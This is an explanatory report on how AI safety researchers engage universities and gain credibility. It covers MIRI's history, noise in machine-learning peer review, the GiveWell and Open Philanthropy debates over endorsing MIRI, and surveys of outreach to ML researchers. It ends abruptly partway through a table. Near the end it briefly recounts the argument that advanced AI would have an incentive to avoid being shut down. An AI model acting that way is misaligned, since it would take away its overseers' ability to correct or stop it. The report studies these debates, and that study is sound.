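# How AI safety researchers engage universities and build institutional credibility

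## Who the AI safety community is and what academic credibility consists of

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Alignment, one part of it, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. The field's founders worried less about the software of their own day than about advanced systems that might escape human control or that someone might misuse on a large scale. Many of them regard such systems as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy, while many people and organisations in the field speak as if only catastrophe counted. How the field is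 defined affects whom governments and the public treat as experts.

The AI safety community is the loose set of researchers, nonprofits, funders and online forums that took up AI risk as a cause. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within that community, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The guide credits much of the growth to field-building, which means enlarging or improving a research field through outreach, training, grants and events instead of doing the research directly. 80,000 Hours does field-building itself, so it has reason to rate it highly. Its best evidence is a survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular field-building project among the main influences on their choice of path. The survey could not measure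 how many of them would have entered the field anyway.

Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of an early Oxford research group, that part of the job is convincing practitioners in other fields that a new topic deserves study. Many of those practitioners work in universities, and most of the AI safety community did not.

### Origins outside the universities

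In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, it originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had come to think that such a system's goals might not fit humane values, and the institute turned to that problem, more than a decade before anyone called it alignment. Between 2006 and 2012 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Those posts led to LessWrong, a community blog where many alignment researchers still publish and argue. Since the 2013 renaming, MIRI has moved much of its effort from research to persuading the public and policymakers that AI development must stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

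The founders had few of the credentials by which outsiders judge science, and their subject had no department to live in. Money and recruits came largely through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes in which a donation or a career does the most good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces how a movement known for malaria nets came to dominate the AI safety world, partly because it took up the risks so early. (Transformer is itself an interested party of a sort: its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the largest funder of AI safety work.)

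Two academics first established AI safety in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* there. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, funded mainly by a $5,555,550 grant from Open Philanthropy (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). The academic and online communities overlapped from early on. Sandberg recalls that Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong partly grew, began in November 2006 as an outreach project of Bostrom's institute.

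Even so, most academics kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they had dismissed the whole community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She also said that safety has since become very popular among computer science students.

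### How a university field confers credibility

Most people who have to decide whether to believe a researcher, such as legislators, journalists and foundation programme officers, have neither the time nor the training to check the research. They look for signs that competent people have already done some checking. Institutional credibility is the trust that outsiders give to work because of the universities, journals, degrees or recognised scientists behind it. Each of the usual signs of credibility supports a fairly specific inference, but outsiders tend to conclude more than the sign justifies.

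A doctorate is the basic credential for entering academic research. Its holder has spent several years on supervised research and defended a thesis before specialists, so an outsider may infer that they can complete a project to their field's standard and know the literature in one, often small, part of it. A doctorate in computer vision is good evidence that someone understands computer vision, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether a future AI system would resist shutdown.

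A faculty post is a stronger sign, because a department chooses a few people from many applicants and commits to them for years. But a hiring panel can reward only work it recognises. Sandberg writes that some of the Oxford institute's own hires had to produce work that the wider academic community and the outside faculty on the appointment panels could understand. Someone whose research falls between philosophy, computer science and forecasting may do excellent work but fit no vacancy, so the lack of a post is poor evidence of a lack of ability.

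Peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is the sign of credibility that outsiders cite most. Most disciplines rely on journals for this, but machine learning relies mainly on annual conferences, above all NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At NeurIPS in 2021, which was typical, authors removed their names from their papers, and at least three unpaid reviewers read and scored nearly every submission. The authors had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed the paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, recommended a decision. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions. Reviewers do not normally rerun the experiments, but an outsider can reasonably infer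 from an acceptance that several specialists read the paper, found no flaw they considered fatal, and preferred it to about three quarters of the other submissions.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conference organisers measured the role of luck in acceptance decisions. They sent copies of a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew of the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23% of the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came back. Committees deciding by lottery at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35%. A second committee would have rejected half of the papers that the first one accepted, and accepted about 15% of those that the first one rejected. The committees rarely agreed on which papers deserved special prominence.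 One picked 29 and the other picked 25, with three in common.

An earlier trial at the same conference, in 2014, had similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits it, puts the overlap between the two committees' accepted papers at around 50%, against 23.5% for two committees choosing at random. The experiments suggest that an accepted paper is about three times as likely as a rejected one to get past a fresh committee. Acceptance is therefore informative, though much less so than the word "peer-reviewed" suggests in a newspaper. Some critics draw harsher conclusions than this evidence supports. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a 2026 essay, dismisses the papers that a big conference accepts as a random 20 to 25% of those submitted. *Rejoinder* (2026), written by statisticians about an experiment at ICML, treats review scores as noisy measurements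 of a paper's hidden quality and finds no compelling reason to abandon formal review.

Noise in reviewing also makes a short publication record weaker evidence of a researcher's ability. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates three annual cycles of conference reviewing, with the noise level fitted to the NeurIPS experiments. By the end, 47% of the simulated authors had at least one acceptance, but their average ability was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than that of the rest. A randomly chosen author with an acceptance would be more able than a randomly chosen author without one about 53% of the time. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including how closely an author's ability tracks the quality of each paper. Luck averages out over a career, so thirty acceptances are much stronger evidence of ability than one.

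A subtler limit of the experiments matters more for AI safety. They measured how far reviewers agree with one another, not how often reviewers are right. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that their own model counts any taste shared by every reader as quality, whether or not the taste is sound. If nearly all the reviewers at a conference think a topic is science fiction, they will reject papers on it very consistently, and the conference will score well on a consistency test. It will also score well if they consistently accept papers on a fashionable topic.

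Growth in submissions has put peer review under further strain. Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled in five years, reaching 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. At ICML that year, the organisers hid watermarks in the papers they sent out, to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that they then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. These rejections penalised reviewers' conduct and did not reflect the merit of the work. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* adds that 21% of the reviews at a 2025 conference were probably AI-generated. It is harder to establish whether reviewing as a whole has got worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) notes that the field lacked a general way of measuring review quality at scale, and that there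 are reasons to believe quality has held up. The NeurIPS experiments give limited support to that view, since the committees were no less consistent in the second one even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

The conferences have begun to limit submissions from authors without a publication record. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, an author may submit at most one paper if neither they nor any of their co-authors has had a paper accepted at a major machine learning venue. A newcomer can avoid the limit by adding an experienced co-author. Because the AI safety community grew up outside the universities, this makes established academics useful to it as co-authors, whatever their views on AI risk.

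Much of the field's work first appears as preprints, which are papers posted publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. A preprint looks like a finished paper, and an outsider can infer little from it beyond who wrote it and where they work. Preprints are also getting harder to judge. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that arXiv has capped individual submissions as AI increases the number of low-quality papers.

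A paper's citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it, shows whether other researchers found the work worth mentioning after publication, which peer review cannot measure. But papers are also cited for bad reasons. Sandberg says that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, which came from a programme linked to the Oxford institute, became "widely cited (and misunderstood)". A count does not show whether the citing papers understood the work or agreed with it. Citation counts also do little to establish the credibility of a young field, because few people work in it and can cite its papers. Some recent papers also contain fictitious references, and Semafor mentions a conference whose papers included hundreds that appeared to be invented.

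Competitive grants are the last of the usual signs of academic credibility. A research council or foundation asks specialists to rank proposals and funds the best, so a grant is evidence that informed people thought a plan worthwhile and the applicant able to carry it out. A grant also partly reflects past standing. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research that already has high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. Bostrom's institute started with none of these, and the funding it could win influenced what it studied. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Its members felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, meaning papers that an established discipline could read and check by its own standards. Sandberg says some of this research served mainly to bring in money.

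A professor's post, doctorate, conference papers, citations and large grant are connected, though an outsider may see them as five independent endorsements. The doctorate helped to win the post, the post and the papers helped to win the grant, and the grant paid for more papers. This process builds on sound early judgments, but it also compounds early luck. The public nonetheless places a great deal of trust in people who have come through this system. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's best interests.

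### Being right, being trusted and having resources

Discussions of the community's standing tend to conflate the correctness of its claims, outsiders' trust in it, and its ability to recruit people and raise money, although it can easily have one without the others.

In its early years, Bostrom's institute was trusted but had little money. It was part of Oxford and produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, yet it could afford only three salaried researchers besides its director. Few professors took Yudkowsky's writing seriously, but it recruited people for decades. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his writing, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

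Neither case shows who was right. MIRI holds that human extinction is the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment. Whether that is true doesn't depend on its staff's degrees or a professor's endorsement, though an endorsement might reasonably change a stranger's estimate of the probability. Being ignored isn't evidence of being right either. Some founders of new fields spent years as outsiders, but so did far more people who were wrong.

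The three influence each other. Money can buy standing, as when a foundation pays for a centre at a famous university under a famous director, and standing attracts money and students. The slow academic habits that produce trust can also catch errors, and Transformer argues that by building its own institutions the field gave up both the guardrails of academia and its inherited legitimacy. An outreach effort could recover the legitimacy without the guardrails, for instance by recruiting eminent supporters who never examine the arguments. It could also recover the guardrails without the legitimacy, for instance by getting searching criticism from unknown postdocs whose involvement doesn't impress government officials. Whether an effort has succeeded therefore depends on which of the two it was meant to recover.

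Three questions follow: how the community brings academics in, what their backing is worth, and how far their expertise extends beyond their own fields.

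## Expert endorsement as a reason to give money

Funders of unusual research rely heavily on public endorsements from people whose judgement others trust, because they have to choose between proposals long before any results arrive and often cannot follow the technical content. In the best-documented case in AI safety, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), in large part because so few eminent people vouched for it. He later decided that he had misread their silence, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he went on to lead, eventually aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

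### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post about the institute's public conference, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He still did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Some of its supporters argued that this hardly mattered, because with human survival at stake, even a minute chance of success made it the best charity available. Karnofsky called this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because it would oblige a donor to pay anyone who told a sufficiently grand story. The institute's leaders rejected it too, so both sides agreed that a donor needed some positive reason to think the work could succeed.

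In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed several of the institute's staff and published his notes. They told him that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the technology investor Peter Thiel. They said two employees were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications to improve its prestige and its engagement with the broader intellectual community. The staff also described a plan to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. They hoped that this would show, among other things, how well the group could reason.

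Karnofsky told the institute that he agreed with many of its most controversial views but suspected that its work would not help. He gave this suspicion little weight because he knew little about AI. He gave more weight to the behaviour of people who he thought "ought to know better". The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had loose connections with the institute, for example as conference speakers, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

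The staff answered by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. He also suggested that the institute could earn credibility through patents, publications outside philosophy or saleable software such as speech recognition. The staff were wary of pursuing the achievements most likely to impress AI researchers, because knowledge that helped people build powerful AI could bring forward the danger they wanted to prevent.

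In a May 2011 conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn told Karnofsky that he knew little about the institute's research output. As a lifelong programmer, he could vouch that its staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problem, and he thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He was endorsing the staff and their choice of problem much more than their research. He also said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". This was early evidence that the experts' silence might not mean disagreement, but Karnofsky did not accept that view for several years.

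In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong. By then he trusted his own objections enough to lead with them. He thought that switching on a vastly superhuman system designed to pursue a benevolent goal would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because nobody could test it first. He also thought the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes. Tools seemed much safer to him, and almost all existing software worked that way. He found the institute's picture of the future too specific to be likely.

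The rest of the critique concerned the institute itself. Karnofsky complained that it avoided measurable tests of its abilities, and he was troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He also wrote that, given the enormous implications of its claims, the institute should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. He looked into two supporters whom people had mentioned to him, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and found no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching them speak, he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Clear statements of agreement from both would have shifted Karnofsky's view only somewhat.

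Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He conceded that the institute generally lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought it more significant that Russell's AI textbook now had several pages on AI risk that discussed Yudkowsky's work. He also described a division of labour in which Bostrom's institute at Oxford could lend the subject a university's credibility while the Singularity Institute pursued research that mainstream academics would find weird. On tools, he and Yudkowsky replied that these could also cause havoc, and that someone would eventually build agents because agents are more powerful.

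### What the argument from silence assumes

Karnofsky argues that a funder cannot judge the work, but that some identifiable group of experts can. If the work were sound, some of those experts would say so publicly. Hardly any have, so he concludes that it is probably unsound.

In many settings, it is reasonable to expect sound work to have expert support. A donor who cannot follow the immunology behind a proposed malaria vaccine can still consult immunologists, and should worry if none of them will back it. This reasoning assumes, however, that experts have examined the work and that those who approve of it are willing to say so. Immunologists read vaccine research as part of their job and lose nothing by praising a promising candidate, but nobody had established that AI researchers had read the institute's arguments. Muehlhauser's admission that the institute had hardly sought endorsements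 made it less likely that they had.

Karnofsky guessed that his technical objection, the difference between tools and agents, had put the experts off and so explained their silence. Friends in technical fields found the idea intuitive. The silence also made the objection look stronger, but he had not heard from the experts themselves that either inference was right.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

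In 2016 Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy, explained his reversal in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He recalled that he had considered the lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise "the most important data point" about the institute. He had assumed that any important topic has a community of qualified experts, and that these experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

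He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. He came to think that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In 2014 he and his colleagues began investigating whether the field's inactivity reflected justified confidence or neglect.

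The publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that year affected Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell specifically agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This was direct evidence against his earlier explanation of the researchers' silence, which was that they had quietly refuted the arguments.

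The same argument may have succeeded because it now came from an Oxford professor. But the book was also better written than the institute's material and appeared when excitement about AI was rising, so the comparison can't show how much the professor's standing mattered.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, helped to organise and fund a meeting in San Juan. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covered economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The scientific organising committee included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The speakers in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" included Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The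 organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission.

Karnofsky's team had paused its inquiry to wait for this meeting and sent two representatives. In an update that March, Open Philanthropy called the conference a major reason for revising its view and cited the open letter that followed it. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported more than 70 signatories, including Russell, Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers. The signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial.

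The letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was more impressed that he found no sign, in the letter or in reports of the meeting, of the strong hidden counterarguments he had predicted. The meeting was an imperfect test, because people who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk probably take it more seriously than those who stay away, and Tallinn, who supported the institute, had helped to pay for the event. But the participants also included senior AI researchers with no stake in the institute, who could easily have raised a decisive objection if they had known of one.

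Karnofsky also had technical reasons for changing his mind. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, and came to think that it might make agents easier to build than tools. When he recommended tools, he had counted on people being able to see how a system reaches its answers, but deep learning, which relies on very large neural networks, seemed to make that extremely hard. He also thought that the institute had become better run. He now shared a house with a former researcher from Bostrom's institute, but he judged his changing social circle a relatively minor influence.

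Karnofsky came to believe that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He decided to treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an idea, and to give more weight to ideas that attracted serious attention among effective altruists. The second decision is harder to defend, because enthusiasm within a like-minded group, like silence outside it, leaves unclear how many people checked the argument and how independently they did so. He acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

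### How much an endorsement or a silence should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether experts have examined a project. Suppose a funder sees 1,000 projects, of which 300 are sound. An expert who examines a project publicly endorses it 60% of the time if it is sound and 10% if it is not.

If the expert examines all 1,000 projects, they endorse 180 sound ones and 70 unsound ones, so an endorsed project has a 72% chance of being sound (180 in 250). The expert stays silent about 120 sound projects and 630 unsound ones, so a project they don't endorse has a 16% chance (120 in 750). If the expert has only a 10% chance of examining any given project, they endorse 18 sound projects and 7 unsound ones, and stay silent about 282 sound and 693 unsound ones. Silence then lowers the chance only to about 29%, from the 30% the funder started with.

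| What the funder learns (all numbers invented) | Chance that the project is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| An expert examined it and stayed silent | 16% |
| An expert with a 10% chance of having examined it stayed silent | about 29% |
| An expert examined it and stayed silent, but only a third of those who approve of a project dare to say so | about 26% |
| An expert examined it and endorsed it | 72% |
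| Ten experts examined it, and at least one endorsed it | about 40% |
| Ten experts examined it, and exactly one endorsed it | under 0.2% |

The fourth row describes experts who approve but keep quiet to protect their reputations. This seems to have happened in AI. When Open Philanthropy explained a later grant, it wrote that MIRI had often communicated about the alignment problem in ways that made mainstream researchers dismiss it, or fear that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Some of the silence Karnofsky noticed may therefore have been a reaction to how MIRI communicated.

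Karnofsky's original view could be defended on the grounds that he relied on the silence of a whole field, which is stronger evidence against a project than one expert's silence. This defence requires that experts do not all neglect the subject for a shared reason, such as its reputation as science fiction. If ten experts each have an independent 10% chance of having examined the project, and all ten stay silent, the chance that it is sound falls to about 20%, and it falls much further with more experts. But if there is a 90% chance that none of the ten looked and a 10% chance that all of them did, their silence leaves the chance at about 29%, the same as one expert's silence would. Karnofsky's conversations in San Francisco suggested that experts were neglecting the subject for shared reasons.

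Endorsements lose much of their value when the people who collect them choose which ones to publish. Suppose ten independent experts each review 300 sound projects and 700 unsound ones. Nearly all the sound projects will win at least one endorsement, but so will about 456 of the unsound ones. A funder who knows only that a project has been endorsed should therefore put the chance that it is sound at 300 in 756, or about 40%, rather than the 72% that would be right if only one expert had been asked. If the funder learns that the other nine experts reviewed the project and declined to endorse it, the chance falls to almost zero. Real experts share training and fashions, so their judgments are not fully independent. In practice, fewer projects would win at least one endorsement, and nine refusals would lower the chance by less.

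Charities and campaigns publish the names of their supporters but seldom mention how many people they approached. Karnofsky's check on Thiel and Kurzweil showed that a supporter also may not agree with the claim their name appears to support. Open letters have similar limits. A list of 70 signatories to a mild statement shows that 70 people accept it, but not how many others declined to sign.

The calculation mostly supports Karnofsky in dismissing the experts' silence while giving great weight to Russell's agreement. This might seem inconsistent, but someone who endorses an argument has presumably considered it, while a silent person may not have. An endorsement is weaker evidence, though, if no field has the relevant expertise. If endorsers back 60% of sound projects and 40% of unsound ones, for example, one endorsement raises the chance that a project is sound only from 30% to about 39%.

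People who cite endorsements also disagree about whose endorsement matters. According to the Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, most people around 2007 dismissed the risk as a concern of internet crackpots. After figures such as Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk expressed concern, along with academics and investors, the post says the objection became that no real experts in the field agreed. That objection may be fair, because a physicist's or an entrepreneur's opinion is weaker evidence about AI than an AI researcher's. But it makes collecting famous names a poor way to persuade a sceptic who has not said in advance which names would count.

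### Paying experts to look

Karnofsky suspected that the experts had not looked into AI safety, and research funding could give them a reason to. Shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in 2015 because it judged that the available $6 million would not cover all the good proposals. There were nearly 300 applicants, and 37 projects won funding, including one at MIRI and several at leading universities. Open Philanthropy described these as the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject, and it made its own larger grants to universities later.

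Research grants pay experts to examine a subject but also give them a reason to speak well of it, so a grant-holder's later endorsement is weaker evidence than an unfunded expert's. The grant round also showed how expert opinion can sound more favourable when someone else reports it. The Future of Life Institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality first-round proposals. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It noted that the institute was both its partner and a fundraiser, and so had an incentive to present the proposals favourably.

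In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's own work instead of waiting for endorsements. MIRI supplied five recent papers and results it considered noteworthy, all from its theoretical research on how to design highly reliable AI systems. Four technical advisers, seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student assessed the work, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written.

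This procedure avoided both weaknesses of the argument from silence. The experts had certainly examined the work, and Open Philanthropy published all the outside reviews of the completed papers, without the reviewers' names, so readers could see the unfavourable ones too. But the procedure could not settle whether the reviewers were the right judges. The outside academics mainly assessed how much progress MIRI had made, and left the advisers to judge whether its research problems mattered for safety. The advisers mostly doubted that they did. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was among the most favourable. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He had also collaborated with MIRI, which was one reason the funder had asked for work by newer staff.

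MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's work, and outsiders had no quick test that could show the work was poor. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2012.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its own technical assessment and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

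A year later Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason it gave was that one machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The outside reviewers had not seen this result in 2016, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. The new reviewer was interested in AI safety, and the wider field regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research.

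By the logic of the worked example, one enthusiast found after a long search is modest evidence, and Open Philanthropy treated it that way, at least in its reasoning. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, and it concluded only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. That was enough for a funder willing to back long shots. In 2016 it had also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it worried less, because it had made several other grants in the field. But donors who saw only the amount could still easily mistake a bet on a long shot for a confident verdict on the research.

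## How university researchers are approached

Open Philanthropy could pay professors to read MIRI's papers, but most academics first hear about AI risk from a colleague, a student presenting a poster, or an email from a stranger. Some people who approach academics talk about the danger itself. Others say little about it and offer a problem that the academic's field already knows how to work on. But a professor who agrees that advanced AI is dangerous may keep working as before, and one who takes up the problem may never think about the danger.

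### Talking about the danger

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is the most detailed first-hand account of such conversations. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had held between 100 and 200 conversations by October 2022, depending on what counts as one. He included short chats, group meetings, invited talks and poster sessions at two gatherings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students. Most of the people he spoke to were doctoral students, and only a handful were professors.

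Most of the researchers Hobbhahn approached were more open than he had expected, as long as he didn't begin with human extinction. When he did, they tended to suspect a version of Pascal's mugging, as Karnofsky had in 2010, or to assume that he wanted attention. Hobbhahn sympathised. He is sceptical himself of claims that fertiliser overuse will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism by which it would.

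He got further by starting with a technical weakness that his listeners recognised, such as how machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, or how hard it is to find out what happens inside them. He also asked people to consider how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was, then to imagine a similar system ten years later and what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it. Many of the conversations reached the subject of extinction, but only after about half an hour.

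Some readers of Hobbhahn's post doubted this was the best order. One pointed out that many academics already took "AI safety" to mean fairness or self-driving cars, and that avoiding the subject of extinction would prolong the confusion. Another, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, had found that conservative academics were often quite responsive to arguments about extinction. The right opening probably depends on the listener, and Hobbhahn's listeners were mostly young European machine learning researchers.

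He had more consistent success with practical advice. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even preprints, but not blog posts. They also wanted to know what they could do without abandoning their own subject. He suggested that reinforcement learning researchers work on designing better reward signals or inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. He suggested that people who studied neural networks work on interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its answers. Academics pointed him to a large literature on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known, and he concluded that the AI safety community sometimes reinvented existing work. Such research, though done for other reasons, may help with AI safety whether or not the researchers care about the risk.

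Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that the problem was very big and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. He thought this was reasonable from their point of view, because doctoral students need publications to graduate and more to get a good postdoc, and AI safety was a small academic field that many regarded as "not serious". Many people preferred to redescribe their current topic so that it sounded like safety, as Hobbhahn admits he once did. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. He suggested this was because their status depended on their existing field, they outranked him, and long experience had taught them to distrust excitement about AI, though he said he had met too few to be sure.

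Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers work on AI safety. This made him more willing to listen to criticism and gave him a goal he could meet in one conversation. He argued that academics who understood the problem could help even if they didn't work on it, because they review papers, influence funding and teach the next generation. About a year after his post, he wrote in a review of it that people had become much more receptive, though by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He guessed that fewer than one in ten either spread the message or meaningfully changed their actions.

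These are Hobbhahn's impressions, and he kept no count of who changed their mind. His belief that the conversations had become easier is hard to interpret. AI had visibly improved, and more respected academics now worked on safety, but he noted that he might also have become better at explaining, earned more trust as a doctoral student, or lowered his standards.

### Interviews, readings and calls

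Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, collected more systematic evidence by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from informal recommendations. Gates recruited participants by cold email and paid them for interviews of 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes the method and includes the first eleven transcripts.

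Gates asked the researchers for their reactions to the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down because they can't achieve their goals once switched off. The researchers were split on both. Sceptics often replied that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it before release, or that nobody would design a system's objective so badly. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would first need to learn more or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Several of the others wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

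When Gates's team contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview, which took less than an hour, had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. However, a lasting effect need not be greater concern about AI, and interviewees who had been paid and listened to politely may have been inclined to give a pleasing answer. The sample was also friendlier than the field. Gates said the invitation had not mentioned AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people already interested in it, but that very few researchers replied and those who did tended to be friendly.

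The interviews suggested that researchers wanted technical material. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, December 2022) reported a small test of this. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR spent about three and a half hours reading or watching the same eight introductions to AI safety in a fixed order. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The introductions were by Jacob Steinhardt, Gates, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith.

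| Overall place | Introduction | Session in which participants read or watched it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | 2nd |
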